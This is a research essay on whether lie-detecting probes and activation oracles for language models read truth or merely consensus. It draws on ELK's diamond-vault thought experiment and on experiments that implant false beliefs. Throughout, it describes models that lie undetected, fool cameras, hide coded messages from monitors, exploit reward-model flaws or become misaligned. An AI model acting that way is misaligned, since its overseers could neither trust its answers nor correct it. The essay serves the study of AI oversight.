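If Bao and colleagues are right about the overlap, their kind of probe would catch every lie here but would also flag all honest dissent. That may be tolerable for someone who has time to investigate every flagged answer. It would be much worse if a flag automatically blocked the answer, because the model could then never tell anyone that the consensus was wrong.

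These figures also depend on how the model behaves. If it were completely honest, it would dissent on all 50 questions where the consensus is wrong, and an acceptance probe would raise 50 false alarms. A model that always gave the accepted answer would lie on those 50 questions without setting off an alarm. Comparing the two models by their number of alarms would therefore favor the one that lies.

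### Why human approval rewards the missed lies

Developers usually train chat models partly on human ratings, using a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback. As Herrmann and Levinstein describe it, the model produces several answers to the same prompt, users rate them, and training makes answers like the higher-rated ones more likely. They add that such methods make models better at telling users what they want to hear.

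Suppose the raters in the illustration hold the consensus view and give low ratings to answers they think are false. They will correctly mark down the 30 lies that contradict the consensus, but they will also mark down the 40 honest dissents. They will approve the 10 conforming lies, because those answers look correct to them. The acceptance probe flags the same 70 answers that the raters mark down.

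Training on these ratings therefore reduces the number of lies that the probe can catch and increases the number that it misses, even if no one trains the model against the probe. In the extreme case, the model gives the accepted answer to all 900 questions. It is then honest 850 times and lies 50 times, and the probe flags none of its answers.

The overlap also means the probe adds little to a human check. A lie detector is useful to a reviewer when it can catch the reviewer's mistakes. An acceptance probe could save a reviewer time by checking thousands of answers, but it makes the same mistakes on the 50 questions the reviewer gets wrong. Christiano and colleagues similarly worry that if training produces a component that answers as people would, people would again be giving the AI an incentive to fool them.

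Some raters instead look at the evidence a model offers, and a good argument for an unpopular answer can persuade them. Their ratings would then differ from the probe's verdicts, and the model would have some incentive to depart from consensus. But that depends on the raters being able to follow the argument, which is least likely on the hardest questions.

### Two cases of mistaken consensus

By 1910, the idea that acid causes ulcers had a slogan, "no acid, no ulcer". In 1954, a study that found no bacteria in the human stomach helped turn the idea into dogma, although its author had not used the silver stain that later made the bacteria visible. According to *The 2005 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine*, an article in the Medical Journal of Australia, specialists argued over which drugs and operations best reduced acid, while researchers studied how smoking, stress and social status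 affected it. In this literature, even people who disagreed with each other assumed that the acid theory was true.

There was contrary evidence. The Greek physician John Lykoudis found in 1958 that antibiotics worked on his own ulcer disease, and he may have later treated more than 30,000 patients. The Journal of the American Medical Association rejected his paper, and a disciplinary committee in Greece fined him. In 1979, the Australian pathologist Robin Warren noticed curved bacteria in a stomach sample. He and Barry Marshall began to study the bacteria's link to ulcers. In 1983, the Gastroenterological Society of Australia turned down a summary of their work for its meeting. The next year, Marshall drank a culture of the bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, and fell ill.

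In its *Press release* (2005), the Nobel Assembly announced a prize for the two men and called their discovery "remarkable and unexpected". The South African newspaper Mail & Guardian quoted the assembly's estimate that the bacterium causes more than 90% of duodenal ulcers and up to 80% of gastric ulcers.

A language model trained on medical texts up to 1980 might have pieced together enough scattered reports to represent the bacterial theory of ulcers as true. If it told a patient that stress was to blame, it would be lying, but an acceptance probe would not flag the lie. If it said that the patient had an infection, the probe would wrongly flag the statement as a lie, and a doctor who reviewed it would probably also have judged it false. The mistake would have harmed the patient, since a short course of antibiotics and acid-reducing drugs can cure the disease, which used to be chronic and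 often disabling.

In 1913, a researcher named Rosenow suggested that streptococcal bacteria cause ulcers. His claim and Marshall's were both outside the consensus of 1980, but only Marshall's was true. A truth probe would have to distinguish the two claims, which an acceptance probe would treat alike.

Geologists made a similar mistake about the continents. In 1912, the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and then drifted apart. He pointed to matching coastlines, rocks and fossils on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Most geologists rejected the idea for about half a century, and many attributed the shared fossils to land bridges that had since sunk. Opinion turned in the 1960s, when surveys found matching magnetic stripes on both sides of ridges in the ocean floor, a sign that new crust forms there and spreads outwards.

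Wegener was right that the continents move but wrong about why. He suggested forces from the earth's rotation and the tides, and critics correctly objected that these were far too weak. In 1930, most geologists rejected both his claim that the continents move and his explanation. If a model had sincerely asserted both, an acceptance probe would have flagged both assertions, though neither would have been a lie. If the model had learned that the forces were too weak and still endorsed Wegener's explanation, the flag on that claim would have been correct.

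The cases also differ in the evidence available to a model. Reports of antibiotics curing ulcers were already in print in the 1950s, so a capable model might have reached the right conclusion long before most doctors did. The magnetic surveys that settled the debate over continental drift did not exist in 1930, so a model trained on the geology of that time could reasonably have been unsure. If it had no view on drift, it could neither lie about it nor honestly disagree with the consensus.

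The cases of Marshall and Wegener show that most experts can hold a false view for decades, and that people writing labels during that time would have recorded it as settled fact. We can't estimate from these cases how often a consensus is wrong, because people remember the two men for being right and forget most of the dissenters who were wrong.

### Where the fault hardly matters

An acceptance probe is a good lie detector if the consensus is almost always right about the questions a model answers. Suppose the consensus in the illustration were wrong on only 5 of 900 questions, and the model lied by agreeing with it on one and honestly disagreed on the other four. With the 30 other lies unchanged, the probe would catch 30 of 31 lies (97%), and 30 of its 34 alarms would be right (88%). Most lies about capital cities, arithmetic or well-documented events contradict a correct consensus.

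Some uses require only the accepted answer. Bao and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B answer each question in a trivia set 20 times, and 55.29% of the answers were correct. They then kept only the 80.26% of answers that a probe rated as more likely true than false, and accuracy rose to 64.06%. These figures imply that the filter kept about 93% of the correct answers and removed about 35% of the wrong ones. A probe that tracked whether an answer is widely accepted would be nearly as useful here, because the correct answer to a trivia question is the one in the reference works.

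False alarms do less harm when someone can check the facts directly. If a model honestly warns that a bridge will fail under a certain load and the probe flags the warning as a lie, an engineer can settle the question by testing a replica, whatever they believed beforehand. Lies that match the consensus remain a problem, because the probe raises no alarm to prompt a test.

The fault also disappears when the model believes what people believe. Suppose it shares the consensus on all 900 questions, including the 50 where the consensus is wrong. Its honest answers then always match the consensus and its lies always contradict it, so the acceptance probe flags every lie and no honest answers. On yes-or-no questions where people have a view, the probe errs exactly when the model's belief differs from theirs, regardless of which belief is right.

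If a probe tracks consensus, it would raise a false alarm when a weak model sincerely stated a mistaken belief about something well known. As models improve, such cases should become rarer, while cases in which the model knows better than people should become more common. Bao and colleagues raise this concern and leave open how their probes would perform on AI systems that surpass human intelligence.

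## Is such a probe the human simulator of eliciting latent knowledge?

An acceptance-tracking probe resembles the human simulator, a failure that Christiano and colleagues described in their 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) for the Alignment Research Center. The probe and the simulator fail in the same cases, but they arrive at their answers differently, and this affects which remedies could work.

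### The diamond in the vault

Christiano and colleagues imagine a vault that holds a diamond. An AI operates its defences, which are too complicated for the owner to run. The AI's main component is a predictor, a model that predicts future camera footage from the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions. People judge samples of predicted footage, another model learns to imitate their judgments, and the AI searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good.

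This search can't distinguish a safe diamond from one that only looks safe. A plan that lets someone swap the diamond for a convincing fake produces the same footage as a plan that keeps the diamond in place, so it gets the same rating. The owner could install more cameras, but the AI would then search for plans that fool those too.

The predictor must have represented the swap somehow, since it correctly predicted what the camera would show afterwards. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer is no, the owner can reject the plan without understanding how the trick works.

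People can't label the hard cases, so they train the reporter on easy ones. They let a weak AI run the vault. This AI may tamper with the camera, but so clumsily that anyone would notice. They hope that a reporter that answers correctly in these cases will still do so when a more capable AI chooses the plan.

### Two ways to compute the answer

To see what the reporter might learn, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a set of variables (nodes) with arrows showing which depend on which. Given the values of some nodes, one can calculate the probabilities of the others. Real models are messier, but a general solution would have to work in this simple case too.

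The two nets divide up the world differently. The human's net has a node for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor's net might instead have a node for every point in space, recording what is there.

The direct translator searches the points in space in the predictor's finished calculation, finds the diamond and sets the human's location node to match. The human simulator takes only the actions and the footage, including predicted footage, from the predictor. It then uses the human's net to work out what a human would conclude from them.

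Some invented numbers show how far apart the answers can be. Suppose the owner thinks there is a 2% chance of a theft, and a 5% chance that a thief would leave the footage looking normal. If nobody takes the diamond, the footage always looks normal. After watching normal footage, the owner's probability that the diamond is there is

0.98 / (0.98 + 0.02 × 0.05) ≈ 0.999

The simulator reports 99.9%. The predictor assigns 97% probability to the object on the pedestal being glass and 3% to it being the diamond, so the translator reports 3%.

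In training, nothing separates the two reporters:

| What happens | Label | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | there | there | there |
| A robber carries it out in full view | gone | gone | gone |
| A robber tapes a crooked photo over the lens and takes it | gone | gone | gone |
| A robber swaps in a perfect fake | no reliable label | there (wrong) | gone |

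The translator and the simulator have the same loss on the first three rows, so the labels don't favour the translator. If people labelled the last row, they would label it "there", and training would favour the simulator.

### Better labels can produce a better simulator

One remedy is to get labels from someone who knows more than the observer. Christiano and colleagues consider having a human run the vault, try to fool other people and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses. The operator exploits one, while the observer thinks of three others and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the answer wrong, and training penalises it.

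However, a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer, who checks all hundred weaknesses, would still fit every label. It would fail only later, when an AI used an attack based on physics that no human knows.

AI assistants could teach people some of that physics. But training a model to predict well may be a more efficient way to find regularities than any process that also has to explain them to people. The predictor could still use regularities that even its best-informed overseers don't understand. The Alignment Research Center's contest rules, *Prizes for ELK proposals* (2022), accordingly include in the "human" net everything people understand after using a fixed budget of AI help.

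Some contestants suggested training the reporter on a series of increasingly careful judges and hoping it would extrapolate to the truth. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022), the reporter might instead learn to imitate a judge somewhat better than the last one in the series, and such a judge would still miss some tampering.

The same problem affects truth probes. If stomach specialists rather than the public label the medical statements, a probe may learn what specialists accept. It would then be more accurate but could still repeat the specialists' mistakes.

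### How far the comparison goes

Both the human simulator and an acceptance-tracking probe are right wherever the people training them could check the answer. The table of probe errors in medicine, like the table for the vault, shows agreement on settled claims and disagreement only where people are wrong or can't tell.

The human simulator models an evaluator who has seen particular evidence, while a consensus probe tracks what a population accepts. In 1984, a simulator of Barry Marshall would have labeled "a bacterium causes ulcers" true, because Marshall had concluded that from his evidence. A probe that tracked acceptance among doctors would have labeled "stress causes ulcers" true instead. An evaluator can be ahead of the consensus or behind it, so training a reporter to agree with one person doesn't necessarily make it agree with most people.

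A linear probe also can't simulate anyone, because a weighted sum is far too little computation to reason as a human would. Christiano and colleagues considered ruling out simulators with a similar restriction, a penalty on complexity. A simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning, while a translator needs only a way to find each human concept in the predictor, so the penalty should favour the translator. They rejected this as a general solution because translation could be more complex than simulation if the predictor were large enough.

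The restriction can fail more simply with a language model. The model learned to predict what people write, so it may already have computed what they would say about a claim. A probe could then read off the result without simulating anyone. In ELK terms, this probe is a translator that reads the node for "people would say the diamond is there" instead of the node for "the diamond is there". It can track acceptance only if the model represents acceptance in a form that a weighted sum can pick up, and it will repeat any mistake the model makes about what people think.

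Reading an earlier layer doesn't reliably avoid this. Christiano and colleagues considered penalising reporters that use late steps of the predictor's computation, since the predictor should compute the diamond's location before the final footage. Their counterexample is a robber who disables the camera first and steals the diamond only if he can do so undetected. Once the camera is disabled, the predictor can compute that the human will believe the diamond is safe before it computes whether the robber will take it.

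The comparison is also unclear for particular facts. There is an accepted view about what causes ulcers, but what is the consensus on whether this diamond is in this vault? There are several possible answers:

- **There is none.** Nobody outside has a view, and the probe's output depends on how the model represents that absence.
- **It follows from general beliefs.** Most people think that diamonds in guarded vaults stay there, so the probe says "there" whatever the footage shows.
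- **It is what most people would conclude from the evidence.** The probe says "there" if the footage looks normal and "gone" if a robber walks out with the diamond.

An acceptance-tracking probe gives a human simulator's answers only on the last reading, and the human being simulated is then a typical member of the public. The model would have to represent how people would react to evidence that most of them have never seen. This is more plausible for chat models than for models that have only learned to predict text, because training on human ratings rewards a model for anticipating what a reader will believe. Testing the probe on obvious thefts could help distinguish the readings, since a probe that follows general beliefs would get them wrong.

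### What the model itself knows

Suppose a probe on a model trained in 1980 marks "Stress causes most peptic ulcers" as true. This could happen in at least three situations, each with different consequences for lie detection.

| What the model represents | What a direct translator would report | If the model asserts that stress is to blame |
|---|---|---|
| A bacterium is to blame, and a linear probe could read this, but the current probe reads acceptance | a bacterium | The model lies, and the current probe misses it |
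| A bacterium is to blame, but no linear probe can read this | a bacterium | The model lies, and a better linear probe would not help |
| Stress is to blame, as doctors believe | stress | The model makes a sincere mistake, and the probe is right not to flag it |

In the last row, the probe is wrong about ulcers but accurately reports what the model has learned. Even a perfect translator would repeat the consensus, because the model contains no better information. It would give a different answer only if the model did, so finding a popular falsehood that a probe marks as true isn't enough to show that the probe tracks acceptance.

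The middle row may look contrived, but Christiano and colleagues give an example that fits it. A translator might check for the diamond by testing whether the 38th and 187th nodes of the predictor's net are equal. Let these nodes be a and b, each either 0 or 1. A linear probe computes ua + vb + c and needs a positive result when they are equal and a negative one when they differ:

- a = b = 0 requires c > 0
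- a = b = 1 requires u + v + c > 0
- a = 1, b = 0 requires u + c < 0
- a = 0, b = 1 requires v + c < 0

Adding the first two conditions gives u + v + 2c > 0, while adding the last two gives u + v + 2c < 0. No weights satisfy both, although the information is fully present in a and b. (The model might compute the comparison itself in a later layer, where a linear probe could then read the result.)

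To tell which situation applies, researchers need evidence about the model's beliefs that doesn't come from the probe. Christiano and colleagues count a reporter as failing only if the model understands the question, the reporter's answer is unambiguously wrong, and the model knows it is wrong. They think a model is most likely to know this when it correctly predicts an event's observable consequences but denies that the event happened.

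One could ask the model to predict the results of an antibiotic trial for ulcers. If it predicts that most patients will recover and stay well, it probably knows more than the probe suggests. If it predicts that antibiotics will do no better than a placebo, it probably shares the doctors' view. This test isn't conclusive, since a model might have learned of reports of successful treatment without connecting them to the cause.

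If the model does seem to know better, researchers could train a new linear probe on other topics where the consensus was wrong, using corrected labels. If the new probe classifies claims about ulcers correctly, the signal was there and the old probe missed it. A failure would be weaker evidence that the signal is missing, because the training data may still have been too limited to find the right direction.

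### Rewarding answers that depend on the world

The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals in its contest and awarded $274,000 in prizes and honourable mentions. One strategy is to reward reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes. Suppose two worlds look identical on camera, but the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. The human simulator has to give the same answer in both, while the direct translator can give different answers.

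The Alignment Research Center replied that a reporter could earn this reward by randomising. Suppose a human who saw the footage would be 60% confident that the diamond is there. The reporter could use the predictor's state as a random seed and answer "there" 60% of the time and "gone" 40%. Its answers would vary with the predictor's state and look reasonable to a human, but they would be unrelated to whether the diamond is there.

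Linear probes have a similar problem, although they can't carry out this scheme. Many directions in activation space vary between statements without representing truth, such as those that track a sentence's topic or length. Rewarding a probe for sensitivity alone could favour any of them.

A stronger proposal rewards a reporter only if its answers help another AI with a task such as guessing the predictor's activations. Random answers wouldn't help much. But the reporter could hide information in its choice of words for the other AI to decode. Even if the reporter were limited to short answers that are checked for consistency, it might still encode information in answers that people can't check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. The contest awarded prizes to versions of the proposal that only this harder counterexample could defeat.

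### Looking for an abnormal reason

Another approach is to examine why the predictor expects to see a diamond. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) proposes starting with cases where the diamond appears safe and really is. Researchers would try to explain, in terms of the model's weights, why it predicts a steady image of a diamond in those cases. For a model that simulates physics, the explanation might be that light reflects off an arrangement of atoms that stays the same. When the model predicts a steady image in a new case, they would check whether this explanation still applies.

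If a robber swaps in a fake between two frames, the image stays the same for a different reason, namely that someone copied the diamond's appearance. Even an atom-for-atom replica would count as an anomaly. Normally, the atoms stay in place because small disturbances can't move them, but here a large disturbance happened to produce the same arrangement. The method would detect this without a reporter to translate the predictor's knowledge into human concepts.

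For lies, the question is why a model makes a claim. In a proposed test case close to this, a character in a story answers a factual question incorrectly, either because the model lacks the answer or because it predicts that the character wouldn't know it or would lie. Different mechanisms may therefore produce the same words.

Consensus is a problem for this approach too. In the vault, the cameras normally show a diamond because a diamond is there. When a language model answers a question about ulcers, it might normally give the answer it does because people say so. The method would then pass a lie that agreed with the consensus and flag honest dissent as an anomaly. It helps here only if the model's ordinary answers come from what it represents as true.

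In 2022, the approach was still a research plan. The Alignment Research Center had no adequate definition of an explanation and thought there was a good chance that finding explanations would be impossible. It suggested testing candidate methods on backdoors, where someone trains a model to misbehave on inputs with a hidden trigger and the method must recognise those inputs. It also described toy versions of the vault in small grid worlds, where it expected an ordinary trained classifier to succeed because there was little reason for a human simulator to be easier to learn.

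### Are activation oracles translators or simulators?

Reporters now exist for real language models. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned language models to answer questions in plain English about another model's activations. Each oracle started as a copy of a chat model and learned to read that model's activations. Karvonen and colleagues then used it on the same model or on versions that had received further training. Its prompt contains placeholder tokens and a question, such as "Is this statement true?" After the oracle's second layer, the method adds the activation v to the placeholder's own activation h, rescaled to the same length:

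h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Because the oracle is a whole language model, it can simulate a human reader, which a linear probe can't. Its training data do little to discourage this.

| Training task | Examples | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the words before or after the activation | 600,000 | the text |
| Answer yes-or-no questions from seven datasets | 336,000 | dataset labels |
| Answer questions about the model's instructions | 64,000 | the instructions |

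The yes-or-no questions include 48,000 examples based on Marks and Tegmark's true and false statements, on which truth and acceptance agree. In the other tasks too, a person could usually get the answer from the text. An oracle could therefore do well by reconstructing the text from the activations and answering as a reader would. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, call this reconstruction "text inversion". Text inversion combined with a reader's judgment is essentially the human simulator's method, with the text in place of the footage.

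Yet oracles sometimes recover information that no reader could infer. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about 100 invented people, such as Maria Silva's favourite food. They gave an oracle only the activations from "My name is Maria Silva" and asked about her. With the full training data, oracles for three open models answered about 14% of such questions correctly, compared with about 5% for untrained ones, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The oracles had never seen activations from a model trained on these facts, so this is evidence that they were translating the activations. But the public had no mistaken beliefs about these invented people, so the experiment couldn't test which answer an oracle gives when a model's information conflicts with public belief.

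Jakkli and colleagues ran a test that resembles the two worlds with identical footage. They gave Qwen 3 32B puzzles that were either complete or missing a key fact, such as a swimming pool's length and width. At a chosen point in its reasoning on an incomplete puzzle, they inserted the exact words it had written for the complete one. They then asked an oracle whether the model was missing information.

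The words at that point were now the same, but the reasoning around them differed. The oracle's output was that information was missing in 57% of cases with the incomplete puzzles and 59% with the complete ones, and its answer was the same in 53 of 54 pairs. It behaved as a human simulator would if the human saw only those words.

An oracle might also answer from its own knowledge. This possibility doesn't arise in the vault story, where the reporter is a small addition to the predictor. When Jakkli and colleagues studied Chinese models that give false answers on politically sensitive topics, the oracle answered as well or better without any activations. Such an oracle could report the truth even when the model it was reading believed a falsehood, and a lie detector that relied on it would then mistake the model's error for a lie.

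The negative results may partly reflect how people used the oracles. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, an oracle barely detected when a model had changed its answer to please the user. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) attributes this largely to calibration, because oracles tend to say "no" whatever the question. On a similar task, the paper's baseline oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUROC of 0.83 when its probabilities for "yes" and "no" were compared. Calibration may not be the whole explanation, since Jakkli and colleagues had already measured AUROC, which was 0.60. Still, the oracle's verdicts on the puzzles could have hidden small differences in its confidence.

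Bauer and colleagues also changed the training data. They had another language model split a model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first. The oracle gets activations from the first part and has to answer the question. This rewards it less for simulating a human reader and more for reading what the model is about to do. But the answer counted as correct is whatever the model went on to write. If the model conceals something in its written reasoning, training rewards the oracle for repeating the concealment.

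*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that avoids question-and-answer labels in the main stage of training. One language model describes an activation in words, another reconstructs the activation from the description, and both are trained to reduce the reconstruction error. This resembles the contest proposal to reward a reporter for helping another AI guess the predictor's activations. Hidden codes are a danger here too, since in some early runs the descriptions degenerated into garbled text while the reconstructions improved.

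To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained the two models on ordinary summaries of text, written by Claude Opus 4.5. These summaries give the words in the descriptions their initial meaning. If the summaries used "true" for claims that people generally accept, the rebuilding model could learn to interpret the word that way, and the later training would not specifically correct this. But if an activation represents both that physicists accept the aether and that there is no aether, a description that mentions both should allow a better reconstruction than one that mentions only the first.

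In one test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that a team including some of them had previously trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers. Its training texts attributed these flaws to an invented Oxford study. The descriptions sometimes mentioned the study, although it appeared nowhere in the text used to train the describing model. But the describing model started as a copy of the examined model, so the information may have come from its own weights.

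## What do probes read when accepted belief and truth come apart?

To find out whether a truth probe follows truth or acceptance, an experiment needs:

- statements on which the truth differs from what people accept today
- evidence, from somewhere other than the probe, that the model knows the truth
- a probe that nobody trained on statements of this kind

Testing whether a probe tracks truth or accepted belief requires statements on which the two differ. Researchers must know the truth about these statements, so the mistaken belief has to belong to another group, such as the general public, the specialists of an earlier time or the inhabitants of an invented world. They also need evidence that the model knows the truth, because otherwise a probe that matches the accepted belief might be correctly detecting the model's own mistake. A probe trained on such statements could show only that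 the activations contain a truth signal, not that ordinary probes read it.

A small experiment could distinguish the two hypotheses because they predict opposite results. It would cover 20 topics, each with a truth that people reject and a falsehood that they accept. A truth-tracking probe should score the truth higher in each pair, while an acceptance-tracking probe should give the falsehood the higher score. If noise made an acceptance-tracking probe score the truth higher in 20% of pairs, the chance of this happening in at least half of the 20 would be about 0.3%. It would be hard to find 20 pairs for which the model can be shown to have learned the truth that the public rejects.

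### Beliefs that people have abandoned

Beliefs that people have since abandoned are the easiest accepted falsehoods to collect. Sturgeon and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write such falsehoods for 15 personas: ten historical figures, from Herodotus to Richard Nixon, and five types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. Each persona has 120 falsehoods that people of the era believed and, for comparison, 120 on matched topics that the same people would have rejected, such as invented events that they would have known never happened.

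The truth probe, trained on Marks and Tegmark's simple statements, had seen none of these. Its average scores, before any rescaling, were:

| Statements | True | Accepted then | Accepted now | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, and known in the era | yes | yes | yes | +0.41 |
| False, but believed in the era | no | yes | no | −1.10 |
| False, and rejected in the era | no | no | no | −0.97 |

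The middle row scored lowest, whereas a probe that followed the beliefs of the era would have scored it close to the top row. The model does represent what an era believed, since a separate probe could tell the two kinds of falsehood apart with 95.2% accuracy. But that probe's direction was almost exactly at right angles to the truth direction, with a cosine of −0.003. The cosine between two random directions would typically differ from zero by about 0.023. The scores are more direct evidence than the cosine, because two directions at right angles can still respond to the same difference when the entries of the activations are correlated.

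This is good evidence that the probe does not track past acceptance. It is not evidence about present acceptance, because the columns for truth and for what people accept now are identical. They match because Claude was asked for claims that are false "by modern scientific/historical consensus". A probe that tracked only today's consensus would therefore produce the same three scores.

Sturgeon and colleagues also collected truths that an era rejected, such as the germ theory of disease for someone living before the 1850s. In the unmodified model, these scored 0.24 lower than truths the era accepted. Only nine of the 15 personas showed a gap in this direction, so it could easily be chance, and the two sets of truths weren't matched by topic. Even a clear result would not have separated truth from current consensus, because the rejected truths are widely accepted now.

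### What role-play does to the scores

Training a model to play a character is another way to separate what it says from what the probe reads. Sturgeon and colleagues compared three kinds of training on Llama 3.3 70B. Persona fine-tuning used 300 questions answered in character. Character training started from a short description of the character's voice and worldview, trained the model to prefer in-character replies, and then trained it on the character's reflections about itself. The third produced emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to 6% of open-ended questions, up from none.

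The rises in probe score are again on the scale from false (0) to true (1). The last two columns show how often the model stood by a false claim when challenged and how often it reasoned from the claim when answering a later question.

| Training | Falsehoods tested | Rise in probe score | Stood by it | Reasoned from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | the era's beliefs | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
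| Character training | the era's beliefs | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | denial of atrocities and praise for those responsible | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. The emergent misalignment row uses different statements, and its behavioural rates cover a wider set than its probe score. At one point, the paper also describes the 0.12 for character training as the rise relative to falsehoods the era rejected, rather than the rise itself.

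With that allowance, the probe moved least for the model that gave up its claims most readily, which fits the conclusion that persona fine-tuning changes only what the model says. But the training data could also explain this result. All 15 personas answered the same 300 questions, which included "Who are you?" and one about a smell that brings back memories. Questions general enough for both Thucydides and Alan Turing can't have produced much text about the aether, so a probe that simply follows what the training text asserts would also have moved little.

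The misaligned models are harder to explain by repeated assertions. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 14B, on computer code with security flaws, and its probe scores for the same atrocity-related falsehoods also rose strongly. The code contained no claims about atrocities, so something other than repeated assertions can raise the scores. The higher scores don't necessarily reflect belief, because the probe may partly be responding to approval. The statements include claims such as that Hitler was "a visionary leader", and the prompt that generated them defined the true member of each pair as factually correct or morally good.

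In the challenge test, researchers presented the false claim as the model's own answer and then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." A model that backs down may never have believed the claim, or it may be deferring to the experts. This ambiguity matters more here than it did for the test's original purpose. Persona-trained models stood by true statements from the era 65% of the time, so they didn't give in to every challenge. Still, a test of whether a model knows better than the consensus shouldn't tell it what the consensus is. A better test would ask questions whose answers depend on the claim, without mentioning anyone's opinion.

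### Facts implanted with synthetic documents

Instead of looking for statements on which a model and the public disagree, researchers can create a disagreement. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used synthetic document fine-tuning. They chose a false claim, had a language model write 40,000 documents that treat it as true, such as news articles, academic papers and textbooks, and trained another model on these together with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Most of their experiments implanted one claim at a time in Llama 3.3 70B. The 24 claims fell into four groups:

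| Kind of claim | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly false | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance. |
| Subtly false | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. |
| False report of an event before the model's training data end | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022. |
| False report of an event after they end | 5 | An uprising against Syria's Assad regime failed in December 2024. |

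They trained a truth probe on 200 statements about unrelated matters, such as whether a named thing is a company, an artist or a plant. They then ran the probe on both answers to a set of questions, where one answer was the real fact and the other was the implanted claim. They counted the implant as successful only if the probe classified the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false.

This happened often for every group except the plainly false claims. The probe's output followed the documents, even where they contradicted facts that the model had previously represented as true.

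The models' behaviour suggests that this was not an error by the probe. One model was taught that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F, and it used that figure when estimating a bakery's maintenance costs or writing code for an oven. Outside the plainly false group, models generally kept their implanted claims through four turns of debate with a second model that pointed out contradictions. If such a model tells a user to set the oven to 450°F, it is making a sincere mistake, and a lie detector should not flag it.

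The experiment therefore meets only one of the requirements, that such cases be new to the probe. There is no sign that the model still represented the truth, and truth and consensus do not differ, since both make the claims false outside the documents and true inside them. For example, the description of the cake claim says that professional bakers recommend the higher temperature, so the training changed what the model could learn about ovens and about bakers' opinions in the same direction.

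In one case, Slocum and colleagues implanted the claim that cakes bake best at 450°F in Qwen3-32B, a model that writes out its reasoning. The model evidently still had some record of what people say, because its reasoning mentioned 350°F as common advice before it settled on 450°F. Applying a truth probe to the implanted claim in that model would be informative, because a probe that read ordinary people's opinion should reject it.

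### A probe that came to favour the normal

Slocum and colleagues also tried to train a probe that could still identify false claims after they had been implanted. They used the same method to implant 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 true facts that they had not implanted. They trained the probe with correct labels on 59 of these 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one.

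The probe identified most of the false claims. It missed all five about events after the model's training cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. Correct labels on disputed cases therefore help, and the activations often contain information that a better probe could find.

But the probe may not be detecting disbelief. When they broke a similar probe's direction down into interpretable features, some tracked falsehood, as one would hope, such as a feature for false statements about geography. Another responded to conspiracy theories and similar claims that are widely discussed but unsupported, and the probe counted it as a sign of falsehood. The probe also counted two features as signs of truth, one for what is normal or typical and one for cautious, traditional choices.

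Slocum and colleagues suspect that this comes from the documents, which used words of surprise far more often than ordinary web text, so a claim introduced as a startling discovery was probably one of the false ones. That is a quirk of the experiment, but the result is close to the failure in question, because the probe learned in part to rate conventional claims as more likely to be true even though the labels were correct. True claims can also be introduced with words of surprise, as "A bacterium causes ulcers" would have been in 1984.

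### Four rival worlds

In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) implanted incompatible accounts of why people use AI assistants. They had a language model write four matched sets of documents based on 1,625 realistic situations, with each set describing a different world. Most users want to help others in the first world, pursue their own legitimate goals in the second, exploit people in the third, and just want to finish the task in the fourth. For example, a researcher who asks for help with a literature review is sharing knowledge in the first world and misleading funders in the third. They trained three copies of Qwen3-32B on each world's 12,358 documents.

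They fitted the truth direction on the original model, using statements about cities and Spanish vocabulary, along with their negations. They then applied it unchanged to the trained models. In each one, claims from that model's own world scored as more true than claims from the other three worlds, and the effect held when they negated the claims.

The four accounts disagree about which motive is most common, so at most one can be right. The probe therefore favoured a false account over its rivals in at least three of the worlds. Because the researchers had fixed the probe's direction in advance, adaptation to the new models can't explain the result.

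Again, though, the models acted on what the probe read. The model trained on the exploitative world attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, while the other models did so for at most 2%. In a game where it could send up to $10 to a recipient who might not repay it, it sent $0.08 to a person with a record of exploiting others but $7.19 to a random device with the same record, so its distrust was specific to people.

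As a test of acceptance, the design has an advantage over the cake claim. The public has no settled view on why most people use AI, so the probe can't have been tracking real-world consensus. But the documents present each motive as an established finding or take it for granted, so a model could learn from them both that users are exploitative and that everyone who has studied the matter thinks so.

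### False facts in the prompt

In these experiments the false claim ends up in the model's weights. A prompt can also supply a false claim, which then conflicts with what the model learned in training.

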